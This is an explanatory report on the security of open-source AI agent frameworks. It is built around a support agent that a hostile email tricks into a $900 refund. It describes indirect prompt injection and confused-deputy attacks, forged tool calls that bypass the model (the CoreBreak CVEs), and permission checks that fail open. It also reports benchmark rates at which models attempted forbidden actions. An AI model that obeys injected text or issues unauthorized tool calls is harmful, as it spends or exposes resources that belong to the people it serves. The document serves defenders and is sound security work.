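# Security and safety design of open-source frameworks for building AI agents

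## What an agent framework does and what can go wrong

An agent framework is a software library that lets a language model take actions. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it search a database or send a payment, a programmer has to surround it with code that sends it input, looks in its output for requests to use a tool, carries out those requests and returns the results. An agent is a model working on a task inside this kind of code. Most developers take much of the code from an open-source framework such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK and add their own instructions and tools. The resulting program is a harness, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines as everything between a person and a model provider that a multi-step agent needs.

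A chatbot that goes wrong can mislead its reader, but an agent with a refund tool can also spend money. An agent's security depends on the framework's code as well as on the model, because that code controls which tools the model can request, what text it receives, and what happens between the model's reply and the tool running.

### The agent loop

Take a shop that puts an agent on its support inbox. The developer supplies three tools: `read_email` fetches a message, `look_up_order` returns the contents and price of an order, and `issue_refund` sends money to a customer through the shop's payment provider. A customer writes that the mug in order 4417 arrived broken and that she would like her $30 back. The run then goes like this:

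1. The framework assembles a request to the model. The request holds the developer's instructions, the task (deal with the next message) and a description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies, either with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it calls `read_email`.
3. The dispatcher, the framework code that receives tool calls, looks up the function with that name and runs it. The function returns the text of the email.
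4. The framework adds this result to the conversation and sends the model a new request. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the framework or the provider's server has to supply the history again each time.
5. The cycle repeats. The model calls `look_up_order` for order 4417, sees the price, and calls `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, 30. The payment provider moves the money. The model then writes a short note to the customer with no tool call in it, and the framework takes that as the end of the run.

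A model turn is one request and its reply, so this refund took four. However, OpenAI's *Running agents* counts a whole run as one "application-level turn", and Joshi also uses "turn" for everything that happens before the harness gives control back to the person. Anyone who sets a turn limit should check what it counts. OpenAI's list of steps matches the one above but adds a branch for handoffs, in which the model hands the task to another agent and the framework switches to that agent and continues.

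Of the three tools, only `issue_refund` has a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent. If the connection drops and the framework retries, reading the email twice does no damage, but refunding twice costs the shop $30. This is why Joshi lets read-only tools start while a reply is still arriving but makes tools that write wait until the reply is complete.

The loop also needs ways to stop when the model never produces a final answer. Joshi lists a person pressing Stop, a spending cap, an unrecoverable failure and a step limit (about 100 in Crewroom, the desktop harness Joshi built). Even a normal ending can be hard to recognize. Crewroom once stored and displayed a reply as complete when the stream had closed without a stated reason for stopping. If a harness runs half a tool call from a cut-off reply, the fault occurs without an attacker.

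### How an email can change the call

Now suppose the sender adds a paragraph written for the shop's software rather than its staff, claiming that a new policy applies to this order and that the correct refund is $900. The danger begins at step 4, when the framework places the email's text in the next request. The model then receives the developer's instructions and the sender's paragraph in the same text. If the model follows the paragraph, it calls `issue_refund` with 900 instead of 30. The dispatcher receives a well-formed call to a real tool, and nothing in its form shows where the number came from.

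This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page, email or PDF that the agent later retrieves. The shop's email is indirect injection. An indirect attacker needs no account on the system or contact with its user.

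Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that a user asks to find and set up a popular software project. The project's readme file contains instructions for AI assistants to download and run a program, and the assistant has a shell tool. Dehghantanha attributes the failure to trust in retrieved text combined with unchecked tool execution. Fixing either problem would block the attack. Defenses against the first include cleaning the input and clearly marking where outside content starts and ends. Dehghantanha judges these measures helpful but not yet reliable.

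The hostile paragraph did its work by crossing a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The support agent has one such boundary where the email enters the request and another where the model's reply enters the dispatcher. Joshi counts six kinds of input that cross into a harness:

- the model's output
- tool results and web content
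- project files, which a stranger may have written
- extensions, including tool servers, which many frameworks reach through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol
- text from other agents
- anything that starts a run when nobody is there

The last item is easy to overlook because it concerns timing more than content. A support agent that starts whenever mail arrives has no one at hand to ask about a $900 refund.

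The sender of the email has no access to the shop's payment account, but the agent does. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. When a user named that file as the place for some output, the compiler overwrote the billing records, because it had no way to check whose authority it was using. Dehghantanha describes the same pattern under the heading of privilege escalation, where an attacker uses the agent's privileges for actions the attacker cannot perform directly. Stronger passwords would not help the shop, since the payment provider receives a valid request with the shop's own credentials.

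The model can also make the wrong tool call without an attacker. It might misread a price, or pick the wrong order from a customer's history, and produce a well-formed call for a $900 refund. A check that compares the refund with the price of the order catches both the mistake and the attack.

### A request, not a decision

Much of the security literature therefore starts by assuming that the model's reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision". Dehghantanha similarly classes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other code must validate before anything runs. On this view, operators should assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

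This is a design rule, not an estimate of how often models follow planted instructions. Models ignore many of them, but a developer cannot list in advance which ones, and whoever owns the payment account bears the cost of a mistake. Web developers adopted the same approach long ago. Their servers check everything a browser sends, although most people using browsers are honest.

Joshi and Dehghantanha disagree about what belongs in the trusted base, the set of parts that security rests on. Joshi excludes the model and everything it reads. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), along with sandboxes and credential stores, because an attacker who tampers with any of these has already won. Both positions make sense, but they suggest different conclusions about the shop's refund limit if it exists only as a sentence in the system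 prompt. In Dehghantanha's scheme the sentence is trusted, but only the model applies it, and both writers distrust the model's output. Joshi's definition is more useful for judging a framework, because under it a limit counts only if code outside the model enforces it.

In the loop, such code belongs between steps 2 and 3. It usually takes the form of per-call authorization, which means checking, before a tool runs, whether that call is allowed with those argument values. For the shop, a few lines of code that compare the refund with the order's price would block the $900 request, whatever the model had read. That check would not stop a $30 refund for a mug that never broke, a false claim that could also fool a human clerk.

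Joshi's catalogue draws only on the author's own harness (Crewroom), manual tests of ten others, and a reading of open-source ones. Because this base is narrow, the catalogue is more useful as a guide to where harnesses break than as evidence of how often they do. Crewroom had passing tests for 56 of the catalogue's 83 separate rules. It missed 14 of the 30 items on the resulting checklist, including the requirement to mark off outside text as data.

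### The main frameworks

If the model only makes requests, other code has to decide what happens next, and the frameworks organize that code in quite different ways.

**LangChain and LangGraph.** LangChain Inc. maintains both. Its *LangGraph overview* describes LangChain as supplying ready-made agent loops and connections to models and tools, and LangGraph as the lower-level runtime underneath. A LangGraph developer defines a graph of nodes, edges and shared state. Each node is a step that may call a model or run plain code, and the edges determine which steps can follow it. The shop could put a plain-code price check between the model's node and the refund node. An email could not then make the agent skip the check, unless the developer had let the model choose the route.

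The **OpenAI Agents SDK** is the plainest message loop of the group. OpenAI maintains it as the successor to Swarm, an earlier experiment. It combines agents, handoffs between them, and guardrails, which check an agent's inputs and outputs. The loop runs inside the developer's own application, so the application controls storage and approvals. OpenAI also sells a hosted alternative, the Agents API, in which the company runs the harness.

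**AutoGen.** AutoGen started at Microsoft Research and became known for group chat, in which several agents take turns posting to a shared conversation. An event-driven core carries the messages. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode and gets no new features. When Microsoft announced its successor, VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that AutoGen would continue to receive bug fixes and security patches. The project's readme has since described it as "community managed going forward" and warned that responses may be limited. Contributors can still submit security patches, but a company that runs AutoGen today should not count on Microsoft to fix a newly discovered flaw on any particular schedule.

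**Microsoft Agent Framework** is the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's older library for business software, and was built by the teams behind both. Microsoft released version 1.0 for Python and .NET on April 3, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Multi-agent work is structured as a graph that routes typed data from step to step, and group chat is still available as one of several ready-made patterns. Development is active. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) presented the general release of the framework's Durable Extension on December 1. Microsoft also advises developers to write an ordinary function whenever a function can do the job, which would remove many risks.

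Developers who move from AutoGen to Microsoft's new framework get a different default for tool calls. AutoGen's standard agent does a single round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit. The new framework's agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer, with safeguards against endless loops. With AutoGen's default, the shop's agent would fetch the hostile email and stop, and other code would have to start it again before it could issue a refund. The new default lets the agent read the email and issue the refund in a single run. Microsoft lists this as a difference in behavior, but it also increases what an attacker can do with one email. The loop safeguards don't prevent this attack, because it needs only a few model turns.

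**CrewAI**, maintained by the company of the same name, is a framework with two layers. A crew is a team of agents that delegate tasks to one another, each with a role, a goal and tools. A flow is the procedure around the crew. It holds the state, responds to events and controls when a crew runs, and CrewAI compares it to a manager. In the shop, a crew might discuss what a customer deserves, while only the flow can issue the refund.

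LlamaIndex, developed by a company of the same name, organizes an application around events. LlamaIndex's *Introduction* describes workflows in which a step receives an event, does some work and returns another event, whose type determines which step runs next. For example, a refund step that accepts only an "approved refund" event cannot start from a raw email. This protection holds as long as ordinary code, not the model, decides when to issue that event.

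**Google's Agent Development Kit** arranges agents in a tree, in which a parent can delegate to the agents below it. It also offers fixed sequences and loops for work that should not depend on a model's choice.

**OpenClaw.** Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in late 2025 as an open-source personal assistant. It is closer to a finished harness than to a library. People run it on their own machines and talk to it through chat apps. A long-running gateway process passes their messages to an agent that can use the machine's files and shell. A stranger's chat message can therefore reach the agent, which could run a shell command in its next turn.

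### Attempt, execution and harm

A fully successful hostile email leads to three separate events. The model attempts a forbidden call by writing `issue_refund` with an amount of 900, the framework's dispatcher executes the call by running the function, and harm follows when $900 leaves the shop's account. The sequence can stop after either of the first two events. A price check in the framework can refuse the call, so it is attempted but not executed. Or the function can run and the payment provider can decline the refund because $900 exceeds the original $30 charge.

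Other authors divide the sequence in similar places. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish model output, agent decision and agent action, and call these terms their own working vocabulary. Dehghantanha traces an attack from a hostile web page to a malicious tool command to a modified system file, and marks points along the path where a defense could stop it.

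The distinction changes the numbers a good deal. In a hypothetical test with 100 hostile emails, the model attempts the bad refund 40 times, the framework blocks 30 of those calls and executes 10, and the payment provider rejects 6 of the 10. The attack success rate, the share of trials that reach a stated goal, is 40% if the goal is an attempted refund, 10% if it is an executed call, and 4% if it is a completed refund. The 40% mostly reflects the model, its instructions and its tools. The framework accounts for the fall to 10%, and the payment provider accounts for the fall to 4%. A vendor could halve the first figure by switching models, without changing the framework. Comparing one product's attempts with another's executions is therefore meaningless.

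An agent can also cause harm without making a forbidden call. The refund for the unbroken mug is one example. Another is an agent that is allowed to look up addresses and send replies, and puts one customer's address in a reply to someone else. A test that only counts forbidden calls would find no problem in either run.

A transcript does not always show correctly whether a tool ran. Joshi's harness distinguishes 21 outcomes for a tool call, including calls that it refused, stopped or never started. In one failure on Joshi's list, a read starts before the provider refuses the rest of the reply, and the harness then tells the model that the tool did not run. A tester who relied on the transcript would miss that execution, so it is safer to count executions at the tool itself or, in the shop's case, in the payment account.

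## How messages and tool calls are represented

A transcript is a list of messages. Each message has a role, which labels whose words it holds, and one or more content blocks. AWS's *HarnessContentBlock*, a reference page for the agents that Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts, lists four kinds of block: text, the model's reasoning, a tool call and a tool result. Besides the tool's name and arguments, a call carries an identifier, which its result repeats. In simplified form, the refund for the broken mug looks like this:

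```
{"type": "tool_call", "id": "c3", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": 4417, "amount": 30}}

{"type": "tool_result", "id": "c3", "content": "Refunded $30"}
```

The whole run takes eight messages:

| Message | Content block | Identifier | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text: the task, to deal with the next email | | user |
| 2 | Tool call: `read_email` | c1 | assistant |
| 3 | Tool result: the customer's email about the mug | c1 | user |
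| 4 | Tool call: `look_up_order` for order 4417 | c2 | assistant |
| 5 | Tool result: one mug, $30 | c2 | user |
| 6 | Tool call: `issue_refund` for order 4417, amount 30 | c3 | assistant |
| 7 | Tool result: refund completed | c3 | user |
| 8 | Text: a short note to the customer | | assistant |

Field names differ between products, and some formats give tool results their own role. In the version above, a stranger's email (message 3) has the same role as the shop's own task (message 1), and only the block type distinguishes them. The list is ordinary data, so any program that can add to it can add an entry with the assistant role, and nothing in message 6 proves that a model wrote it.

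### One result for each call

Under Joshi's rule, every call the model issues gets exactly one result, which the harness matches by identifier and stores in the order of the calls. The identifier matters most when a reply contains several calls. Suppose the customer also asks about a $90 teapot in another order. The model requests both look-ups at once, and the teapot's result comes back first. A harness that assigns each arriving result to the oldest open call would record $90 as the price of the mug. Joshi describes this mix-up on the user's screen, where the wrong entry shows as finished. The same mix-up in the history that the model reads could lead to a wrong refund.

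The fix is to keep unfinished tool calls in a table indexed by identifier. Storing the results in call order then makes every replay of the run come out the same, and writing each result to disk as soon as it arrives preserves the results of finished calls if the program crashes.

Some calls never produce a result, for example because a person pressed Stop before the call started. Many model providers reject a history that contains a call without a result, so the harness has to write a stand-in. If the connection drops after the payment provider has moved the $30, the stand-in should read "outcome unknown", because "failed" could lead the model to refund the customer again.

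An identifier can also end up with two results. According to Joshi, a retried reply may reuse the identifiers of the abandoned one, and weaker models sometimes send blank or repeated identifiers within a single reply. If a $30 refund and a $90 refund both have the identifier c3, a manager's approval of c3 could release either. A framework can avoid this by assigning its own identifier to each call when it arrives. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, passed the tests of the matching rule, but those tests used scripted replies instead of a real model.

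### Incomplete and abandoned replies

Most providers stream a reply in pieces, so a call's arguments arrive a few characters at a time. If the connection drops after the "3" in a call to refund $30, the harness holds a fragment it cannot parse. Some harnesses repair malformed calls, and adding the missing brackets here would produce a valid call to refund $3. Joshi allows a repair only when the call has exactly one possible reading, and this fragment has many.

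A complete reply normally comes with a stop reason, and a harness should check for one before it runs anything with a side effect. Joshi also requires each run to record exactly one reason for ending. Without it, a harness may record an error as "completed", and anyone who investigates later will see a history that looks normal. Some harnesses have the model call a special tool to finish, which lets them check for pending work first. But the model may write an introductory sentence next to that call, and a harness that treats the sentence as the final answer will stop too early.

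After a failed reply, the harness usually asks the model again. By then, read-only calls from the first attempt may already have started. Crewroom stops any that are still running, gives them the result "discarded" and withdraws the partial text from every output. Other harnesses keep the partial text, mark it as partial and ask the model to continue. Either approach can work, but leaving the first attempt only partly in place is dangerous because a command from it can keep running under an identifier that the model never received.

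Blocks within a reply can also be stored in the wrong order. Some providers close the block containing the opening sentence only after the tool call that follows it, so a harness that stores blocks as they close would place "I'll check the price first" after the tool call that checks it. Joshi's solution is to hold each finished block until all earlier ones have closed. Some models also need the harness to return their signed reasoning blocks with the next request, but a provider may reject those blocks after the user switches models.

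### CoreBreak

All these rules assume that the tool call came from the model. On August 5, 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi gave a talk that the security company Straiker listed as *The CoreBreak Attack*. They showed that products from Amazon, Google and Vercel would run tool calls that no model turn had produced.

Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't require persuading the model of anything. As trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out, input filters and hardened system prompts don't help when the request never reaches the model. A price check inside the refund function would still have worked, because it runs however the call arrives.

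A dispatcher may run a tool call without a new model turn in order to resume an interrupted run. If a crash or a wait for approval stops the run after the model requests a tool call but before the tool runs, the saved message list ends with an unanswered call. The framework can run that call when it resumes. This is safe as long as only the framework can write to the list.

The table gives each flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue and its severity on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10.

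| Product | Flaw | Severity | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | A valid login | On AWS's servers by July 31, 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | A way to put events into the session history | Version 2.5.0, July 16 |
| Vercel `@ai-sdk/harness-codex` | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Untrusted code in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session with host tools | Version 1.0.29, July 10 |
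| Vercel `@ai-sdk/harness-opencode` | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | The same | Version 1.0.28, July 10 |

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a hosted service for running agents, and customers' programs send messages to its harness. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the harness could run a tool directly when the newest message in a request contained a tool call. The sender could call only the tools configured on that harness. For the shop, those include `issue_refund`, and the sender would choose the amount. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists the severity as 8.6. AWS now rejects such messages before they reach the agent loop, and customers did not need to install anything.

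Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) had a flaw in how it handled approvals. When a tool needs a person's confirmation, ADK pauses and waits for a response that refers to the original call. According to *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. An attacker who could write to the session history could therefore take a manager's approval of a $30 refund and use it for a $900 refund, or approve a call that the model never made.

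trackr.live describes a second route, in ADK's resumable mode, where the framework accepted tool calls inside events that a user had written. Version 2.5.0 closed both. For runs before that version, an approval record cannot by itself prove that the person approved the call that ran.

Two packages connect Vercel's AI SDK to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode, which run in a sandbox. A relay lets the sandboxed agent use tools on the host machine, such as looking up secrets or deploying software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the relay in the OpenCode package accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, so a malicious software dependency in the sandbox could get its requests accepted. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches the tool name and input of a call the model has just made, and each authorization works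 once. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the same flaw and fix for Codex but mistakenly gives the name of the OpenCode package, so anyone auditing versions should check both packages.

Google scored its own flaw 9.3 on the assumption that an attacker needs no privileges, but trackr.live notes that this depends on how the developer built the application. A shop would be much less exposed than that score suggests if only its own server could write to the session history. Vercel's flaws score lower and require hostile code in the sandbox, but a sandbox is meant to contain such code. trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone had used any of the four flaws in a real attack.

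### The gap in Strands

AWS's fix covers the managed harness but not Strands, the underlying open-source agent SDK, which developers can run themselves. In early August 2026, trackr.live found that the Python version of Strands still skipped the model when the latest message contained a tool call. Strands then had no CVE and no patched release.

According to Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, the SDK treats an agent's message history as trusted input. If the history ends with a tool call, the agent runs it "with no model call in between". Developers who must accept history from outside have to remove such calls themselves, and check again after each removal because another tool call may now be at the end.

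AWS takes a similar position on programs that customers deploy on AgentCore Runtime without the managed harness. As of late November 2026, AWS's *Security and access controls* stated that Runtime "provides no server-side protection" against these blocks and told developers to verify that the incoming prompt is a string. The check is easy to forget because a program that passes a field called "prompt" straight to the agent works in testing, even though a caller can put a list of content blocks in that field.

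A library can reasonably trust history that its own code writes, but trusting history is a poor default where new input comes in. A separate function for resuming a run would remove much of the risk, because ordinary input could then never count as a pending tool call.

Stripping tool calls also leaves forged results in place. Strands Agents warns that a forged result can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. In the shop, a forged result for `look_up_order` could give the mug's price as $900. If the refund check reads the price from the conversation, it will approve a $900 refund, so it should query the order database instead.

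### Tying each call to a model turn

CoreBreak implies that a dispatcher should run a tool call only if the call's identifier, tool name and arguments all match a recorded model turn. Callers must not be able to write that record, and the call must not have run before.

The most direct approach is to keep the transcript on the server. In August, trackr.live described a documented AWS procedure for tools that run in the customer's own program, in which the customer sent back the model's call together with the result. By late November, AWS's documentation described a stricter procedure, in which the harness stores the model's call in the session and only a matching result can resume the session. The July repair checked a tool call's position in the request, whereas this procedure compares the result with a stored record. However, the server must keep state for every session, and the method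 fails if other parties can write to the store, as ADK's session history showed. The same danger arises when a framework loads saved messages from a place that others can edit.

Issued identifiers work well when the request comes from another process. In Vercel's fix, the model's call creates a short-lived, single-use permission for that exact tool and input. Without such a record, an identifier is weak evidence that a request is genuine. Pydantic AI, another open-source framework, stores a run identifier and a conversation identifier with each model reply. But its documentation shows how to pass an existing history into a new run, and anyone who can edit that history can copy the identifiers.

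If the server signs tool calls, the client can hold the transcript. The server computes a code from the call and a secret key, then recomputes it later to check that the call hasn't been changed. This proves where the call came from, but it doesn't stop a signed $30 refund from being submitted twice. Willison (2026) discusses a related weakness in the encrypted reasoning blocks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to clients. Researchers could replay these blocks across sessions, users and models, and so recover hidden reasoning. A signature on a tool call should therefore cover the session and an expiry time as well as the call. To prevent reuse within the session, the server also has to remember which calls have run, so it still has to store some state. For the shop, whose server already holds the conversation, a protected transcript is simpler.

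Logs can show whether a framework followed the rule. trackr.live recommends an alert for every tool run without a model call before it in the same turn. The order matters because the framework often sends the result of a forged call to the model, which creates a genuine model call after the tool run. A search that only checks whether both events occurred would miss the forgery. trackr.live's sample search compares only the first tool run with the first model call, so it misses forged calls later in the run, as the article acknowledges.

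### Marking outside text as data

A call can pass all these checks and still be a bad one, like the $900 refund, which the model itself wrote after reading the hostile email. Frameworks try to prevent such calls earlier by marking outside text as data. The tool result block does this weakly. A fence is stronger. The framework puts a marker before and after the email, and the developer instructs the model to treat the text between them as information.

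Joshi lists some additions to the fence. The framework can strip invisible characters, which the model would see but a person reading the email would not. It can also limit the length of outside text or refuse it, though this will also block some legitimate text.

If the email contains a copy of the fence's closing marker, the text after it appears to be outside the fence, so the framework should remove such copies or choose an unpredictable marker for each request. Joshi also warns against telling the model that text in "reminder" tags is authoritative while placing recalled memories in the same tags. If the agent had saved an email to memory, the model could then treat its text as instructions from the developer.

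Even a well-made fence does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions inside it. Roles, block types and markers are separate fields only in the framework's code. Before the model processes a request, the provider turns the whole list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and the markers become tokens like the rest. Training can make a model less likely to obey text inside a fence, but it may still follow instructions in a persuasive email. Joshi leaves open whether fences change a model's behavior under injection at all.

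Marks are more dependable when ordinary code acts on them. Some designs use code outside the model to track where each argument value came from. Joshi's simpler requirement is that outside text never counts as a person's consent. Crewroom passed its tests of this requirement even though it did not reliably fence outside text. If an email says the manager has already approved a refund, the model may treat this as true, but the permission code still requires the manager's approval.

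## Deciding which tool calls may run

Matching calls to model turns does not stop the $900 refund, because the model did write that call, and the fence around the email has already failed. The framework's last chance to block the refund is just before the dispatcher runs the refund function. Tool exposure, schema validation and per-call authorization can all happen at that point, but only authorization checks the size of the refund.

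### Three checks on one call

Tool exposure is the choice of which tools an agent can see and name. Some papers call it capability gating. Schema validation compares the arguments with the types that the tool declares. Per-call authorization judges the values themselves, for this user and this task. Four calls from the shop's agent show the difference:

| Call | Exposed tool? | Valid types? | Authorized? |
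|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_customer(4417)` | No | | |
| `issue_refund(4417, "everything")` | Yes | No | |
| `issue_refund(4417, 900)` | Yes | Yes | No, the mug cost $30 |
| `issue_refund(4417, 30)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer can put some authorization in the schema, for instance by declaring a maximum amount of $500. But the same schema covers every order, and a sensible limit for a mug is far too low for a $400 coffee machine. The right limit is in the shop's order records. Removing the refund tool would also stop the attack, but it would prevent the honest customer from getting a refund.

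According to the documentation of a Rust agent kit on docs.rs, an approval policy that decides by tool name cannot allow a tool but forbid certain arguments. The kit therefore has a separate guardrail that receives the arguments and can allow, deny or narrow the call.

### An audit of three libraries

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that connects agents to the payments company Stripe, each at a fixed version. Mellafe Zuvic looked for ordinary code that checks a call's actual argument values after the model emits it and before any side effect, and refuses the call if the check fails. None of the three did this by default.

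In LangChain's older agent code, a parser turns the model's reply into a tool name and an input. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph's `ToolNode` does the same lookup. On both paths, shared code usually validates the shape of the input and then calls the function, with no policy check in between. A developer can attach callbacks, which are functions that run at events such as the start of a tool call, but a callback's return value cannot block the call.

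LlamaIndex's dispatcher checks that the requested tool name exists, then passes the model's arguments straight to the function. If the name doesn't exist, the model receives a "tool not found" result and the framework raises no security event, so an attacker's probing could look like an ordinary bug. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author wrote an approval step into the tool.

The Stripe toolkit has the highest stakes. It offers a fixed list of permitted actions, and the developer can also limit what the Stripe API key may do. Both controls are useful, but they restrict only which kinds of operation may run. For a permitted operation, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer, payment or redirect address the model supplied.

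Mellafe Zuvic also ran a demonstration with real LangChain tools and a mock merchant account. A fixed text, standing in for a compromised model's reply, contained a tool call to change the merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. Because the reply was fixed, the demonstration shows how these frameworks handle a bad call but doesn't measure how often models write one.

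The audit covers only default behavior in public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, did not see what Stripe's own servers add, and does not claim a CVE. The maintainers could reply that this check is the job of the integrator, the developer who builds an application on the framework, and Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the libraries are designed this way. The reply is partly right, since LangChain has no data on what a mug costs. However, a framework could still block any tool with side effects until the developer attaches a rule to it, and none of the three did.

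### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed repair is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each call with a policy that the operator wrote in advance, and no language model takes part in the decision. The stages run in this order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses an unlisted tool or a misspelled name.
2. **Allowed values.** For each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be on that argument's list.
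3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
4. **Idempotency key.** This is a unique label for one intended operation, which lets a payment provider recognize a retry. If a tool needs a key and the trusted part of the application has not supplied one, ScopeGate refuses the call.
5. **Default deny.** Only a call that passes every stage runs. An error inside ScopeGate also counts as a refusal.

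Mellafe Zuvic sent the same payout call through ScopeGate. The call passed the scope stage because the policy listed `update_payout_account`. At the next stage, ScopeGate compared `acct_ATTACKER_999` with the list of verified accounts, which held only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, and blocked the call. The function never ran, and the mock merchant account did not change.

The shop's refund is harder for this design. The money ceiling is one fixed number per tool, so a ceiling of $500 blocks the $900 refund but allows a $400 refund for the $30 mug. The shop would still have to compare each refund with the order's price itself. The published algorithm also does not check arguments that the operator forgot to restrict. It checks that an idempotency key exists but not whether it has been used before, so the payment provider has to catch duplicates. Free text is also hard to restrict, because nobody can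 list every acceptable email body. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs, instead restrict calls by where their data came from.

In the tests, ScopeGate allowed 0 of 48 prepared attacks, which included look-alike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names, values of the wrong type and odd amounts. While building this set, Mellafe Zuvic found a flaw in an earlier version involving the special value NaN ("not a number"). Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The earlier version refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, so it let NaN through. The repaired version requires the amount to lie inside the range, which NaN does not.

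In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 received ScopeGate's reasons for refusing its calls and could try again. It made 40 attempts in all. Of these, 29 were unauthorized, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine others were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate check, ScopeGate refused none of 10 benign calls.

The attack results are good evidence that the comparison code works, at least against these attacks. The benign result is much weaker evidence that the gate lets legitimate calls through. A gate like this refuses such calls mainly when its lists are incomplete or out of date, and ten calls to a mock merchant are not enough to tell how often that would happen in a real shop.

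Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark gives a rough idea of how often such a gate would need to block a call. It tested 27 models with attack texts that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, against 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The test setup blocked real effects, so these rates count only attempts. Individual models varied widely, from gpt-4o-mini, which attempted the action every time, to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which never did. The wording of the attack also made a large difference. The model glm-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the request was crude and in all of them when it seemed to fit the task.

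One person wrote the attack texts, and the benchmark reports no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. Still, a shop that moves its support agent to a cheaper model should expect more bad tool calls to reach the dispatcher.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

ScopeGate works in the payout example because the hostile text could change the account in the call but not the list of verified accounts. If the model wrote the list too, the same email could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

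An attacker can get a tool call approved indirectly, by changing the data that the check relies on, and this route is easy to miss. Suppose a shop's payment check reads verified supplier accounts from a customer database, which another agent updates from email. If an attacker sends an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, that agent updates the record and the payment check approves the attacker's account, even though every component works as designed.

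The same objection applies to systems that infer what the user wants and authorize calls on that basis. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* accepts inferred intent as one input to a risk decision, but warns that an attacker can shape it through the same text that reaches the model. Cloudflare puts enforcement in the harness, which tool calls pass through, and in the network.

Letting a model interpret the policy causes errors even when nobody is attacking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program in which a model reads each tool's name, description and schema and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. The user then sets a rule for each kind of action. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should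 have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

Mellafe Zuvic's rule forbids even asking a coding assistant to draft the policy file. That seems stricter than most teams need if a person reads each rule in the file and no outside text reached the assistant. But it is right for anything that updates the policy automatically.

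### Where current frameworks fail open

A check that fails open lets a tool call run when no rule covers it or when the check itself breaks, while one that fails closed blocks the call. Many approval features fail open when no rule covers a call, because developers must switch approval on for each tool, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* and Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describe. AWS takes the opposite approach on Bedrock AgentCore, where a gateway checks every tool request against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules.

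| Layer | What it can check | Call that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS gateway with Cedar | Caller's role, tool inputs, time of day | Refused (closed) |
| Strands Agents approval handler | Whether the developer already allows or trusts the tool | Waits for a person (closed) |
| LangChain approval middleware | Tool name, and argument values if the developer adds a test | Runs (open) |
| OpenAI `needs_approval` | Tool name, or arguments through a developer's function | Runs (open) |
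| OpenAI tool guardrails | Anything the developer codes, before and after the call | Runs (open) |
| Microsoft Agent Framework approvals | Whether the developer marked the function | Runs (open) |

The open defaults spare developers many prompts about harmless look-ups, but they are risky when someone adds a tool later. If the shop adds `send_gift_card` to a LangChain agent and forgets to list it for approval, the agent can send gift cards without asking. In Strands, the same oversight produces a prompt. The Model Context Protocol is also open by default. Microsoft points out that it has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a tool runs, and released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit to add one.

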